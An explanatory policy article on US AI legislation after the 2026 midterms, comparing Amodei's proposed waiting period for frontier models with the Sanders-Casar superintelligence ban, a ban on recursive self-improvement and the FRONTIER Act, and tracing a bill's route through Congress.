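The Democrats won both houses by wide margins in November. CyberScoop describes a broad voter backlash against AI, data centres and Silicon Valley's influence on policy. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had said in September that regulating AI would be a top priority for a Democratic majority. Parks (2026), in *Dario Amodei renews call for AI guardrails with second public essay*, writes that AI legislation could reach a decisive point in the new Congress. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), predicts hearings and subpoenas.

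AI did not seem to decide votes in the election outside some local races and ballot measures, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026). Candidates of both parties talked about lost jobs, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. A new member of Congress could keep promises on all of these issues without voting on how soon a company may use a model to build its successor. Transformer did find, however, that campaign groups favouring AI safety had done well and the industry's groups badly, and it considered strong legislation much more likely than before.

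Polls show wide support for slower AI development in general. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) cites the Quinnipiac poll and compares five surveys, all of which found more negative than positive views.

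None of these questions covers a waiting period or what people would give up to get one. Support might fall if opponents told voters that a slowdown would help China or delay new medicines, and it might rise after another incident like the attack on Hugging Face. A bill will need Republican votes, so the most useful finding for Amodei is that Republican voters also think AI is moving too fast.

### The rival bills

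Amodei's outline is moderate compared with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again demanded a pause and a ban, as Newsweek reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (December 2026).

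*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, opposes the bill. It also reports that Casar has named a narrower ban, only on recursive self-improvement (RSI), as a priority for the next Congress. The table compares the bill and Casar's ban with Amodei's waiting period, using the earlier example of a company that has finished Model B and wants to build Model C. The last column assumes that Casar's ban would cover at least full RSI.

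| Activity | Amodei's waiting period | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban on recursive self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling access to Model B | Allowed throughout | Forbidden if Model B has a precursor trait | Allowed |
| Having Model B write code for Model C after day 90 | Allowed | Forbidden during the pause | Depends on the definition |
| Having Model B build Model C without people after day 90 | Allowed unless an agency extends the wait | Forbidden | Forbidden |
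| Building a more capable Model C with human researchers alone | Allowed | Forbidden during the pause | Allowed |
| Building superintelligence | Allowed if the company observes every wait | Forbidden | Allowed if people do the research |

Amodei's other principles could still lead the government to block some of what the waiting period allows. But the Sanders-Casar bill would rule out superintelligence permanently, which nothing in his outline does. People who think careful companies can build superintelligence safely will find the bill far too broad, while those who think nobody can build it safely will see little point in making companies wait 90 days.

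The dispute over today's models comes from the precursor traits. A short list of clearly dangerous abilities might not affect most products, but a long or vague list could take widely used models off the market. Many members of Congress who want slower development would probably vote against a bill that took away a service their constituents use every day.

Casar's narrower ban would be more awkward for Amodei to oppose, because he has called full RSI dangerous. The ban would forbid it outright, while the waiting period alone would only postpone it. A bill could include both rules. The waiting period would slow a company that gradually handed its research over to AI, and the ban would stop the company from handing over all of it, if Congress could write a workable definition of full RSI.

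The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would be easier to pass than either ban. Its licensed evaluators fit Amodei's second principle, but it would also override state laws that he now says he wants to keep. Legislators could add a waiting period to it, which may be more realistic than passing one in a separate bill. Amodei would then have to decide how much state law he would give up for the amended bill.

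### From outline to law

Bills that Congress has not passed by January 3 lapse, so the sponsors of all these bills will have to reintroduce them. A pacing bill would then have to get through the following steps.

| Step | What the bill needs | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | A sponsor in either house | Nobody |
| House committee | A majority of the members | The chair, by not scheduling a vote |
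| House floor | A simple majority | The Speaker, by not bringing it up |
| Senate committee | A majority of the members | The chair |
| Senate floor | 60 votes to end debate, then a simple majority | Any 41 senators |
| Final text | Identical wording in both houses | Either house |
| White House | The president's signature, or two thirds of each house to override a veto | President Trump |
| Enforcement | An agency with rules, staff and money | The agency's leaders, Congress through its budget, or a court |

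Democrats will choose the Speaker and the committee chairs, so the steps in the House and the Senate committee should be the easiest. The Senate floor will be harder, because Democrats will almost certainly need some Republican votes to reach 60. Getting them looks possible, since the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were reportedly close in October to proposing a federal AI bill with a Democrat. But neither senator has committed to slowing AI companies down, and a bill acceptable to every company might not contain a waiting period.

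Trump is the largest obstacle. *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026) reported in September that he had mostly dismissed concerns about AI as fearmongering. *Trump Slams Anthropic CEO Who Sounded Alarm About AI Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that he attacked Amodei for raising the alarm. Two weeks later, he signed a safety accord with Anthropic and five other companies, so his position can change quickly. His Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw a model in June, so he may object less to blocking models than to a law that tells him how and when to do it.

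If Trump vetoed the bill, Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him, assuming every member voted. Many Republicans would have to vote against him. Supporters could instead attach the bill to one he wants, as lawmakers did when they added the three chip bills to the annual defence bill. He would then have to veto the whole package to stop the waiting period.

That route is slow because Congress usually finishes the defence bill in December. A waiting period attached to the next one might not become law until the end of 2027. Lifland and his colleagues think that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI will probably be able to fully automate AI research before then. A separate bill could pass by the summer, but Congress rarely moves that fast on such a contested subject.

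Congress could save some time after the law passed by writing the length of the waiting period and a workable definition of a frontier model into it. Companies would then have to comply from the date the law set. If Congress left those details to an agency, officials would first have to write rules, which companies could challenge in court. Trump's appointees would run that agency until January 2029, and they could write the rules slowly.
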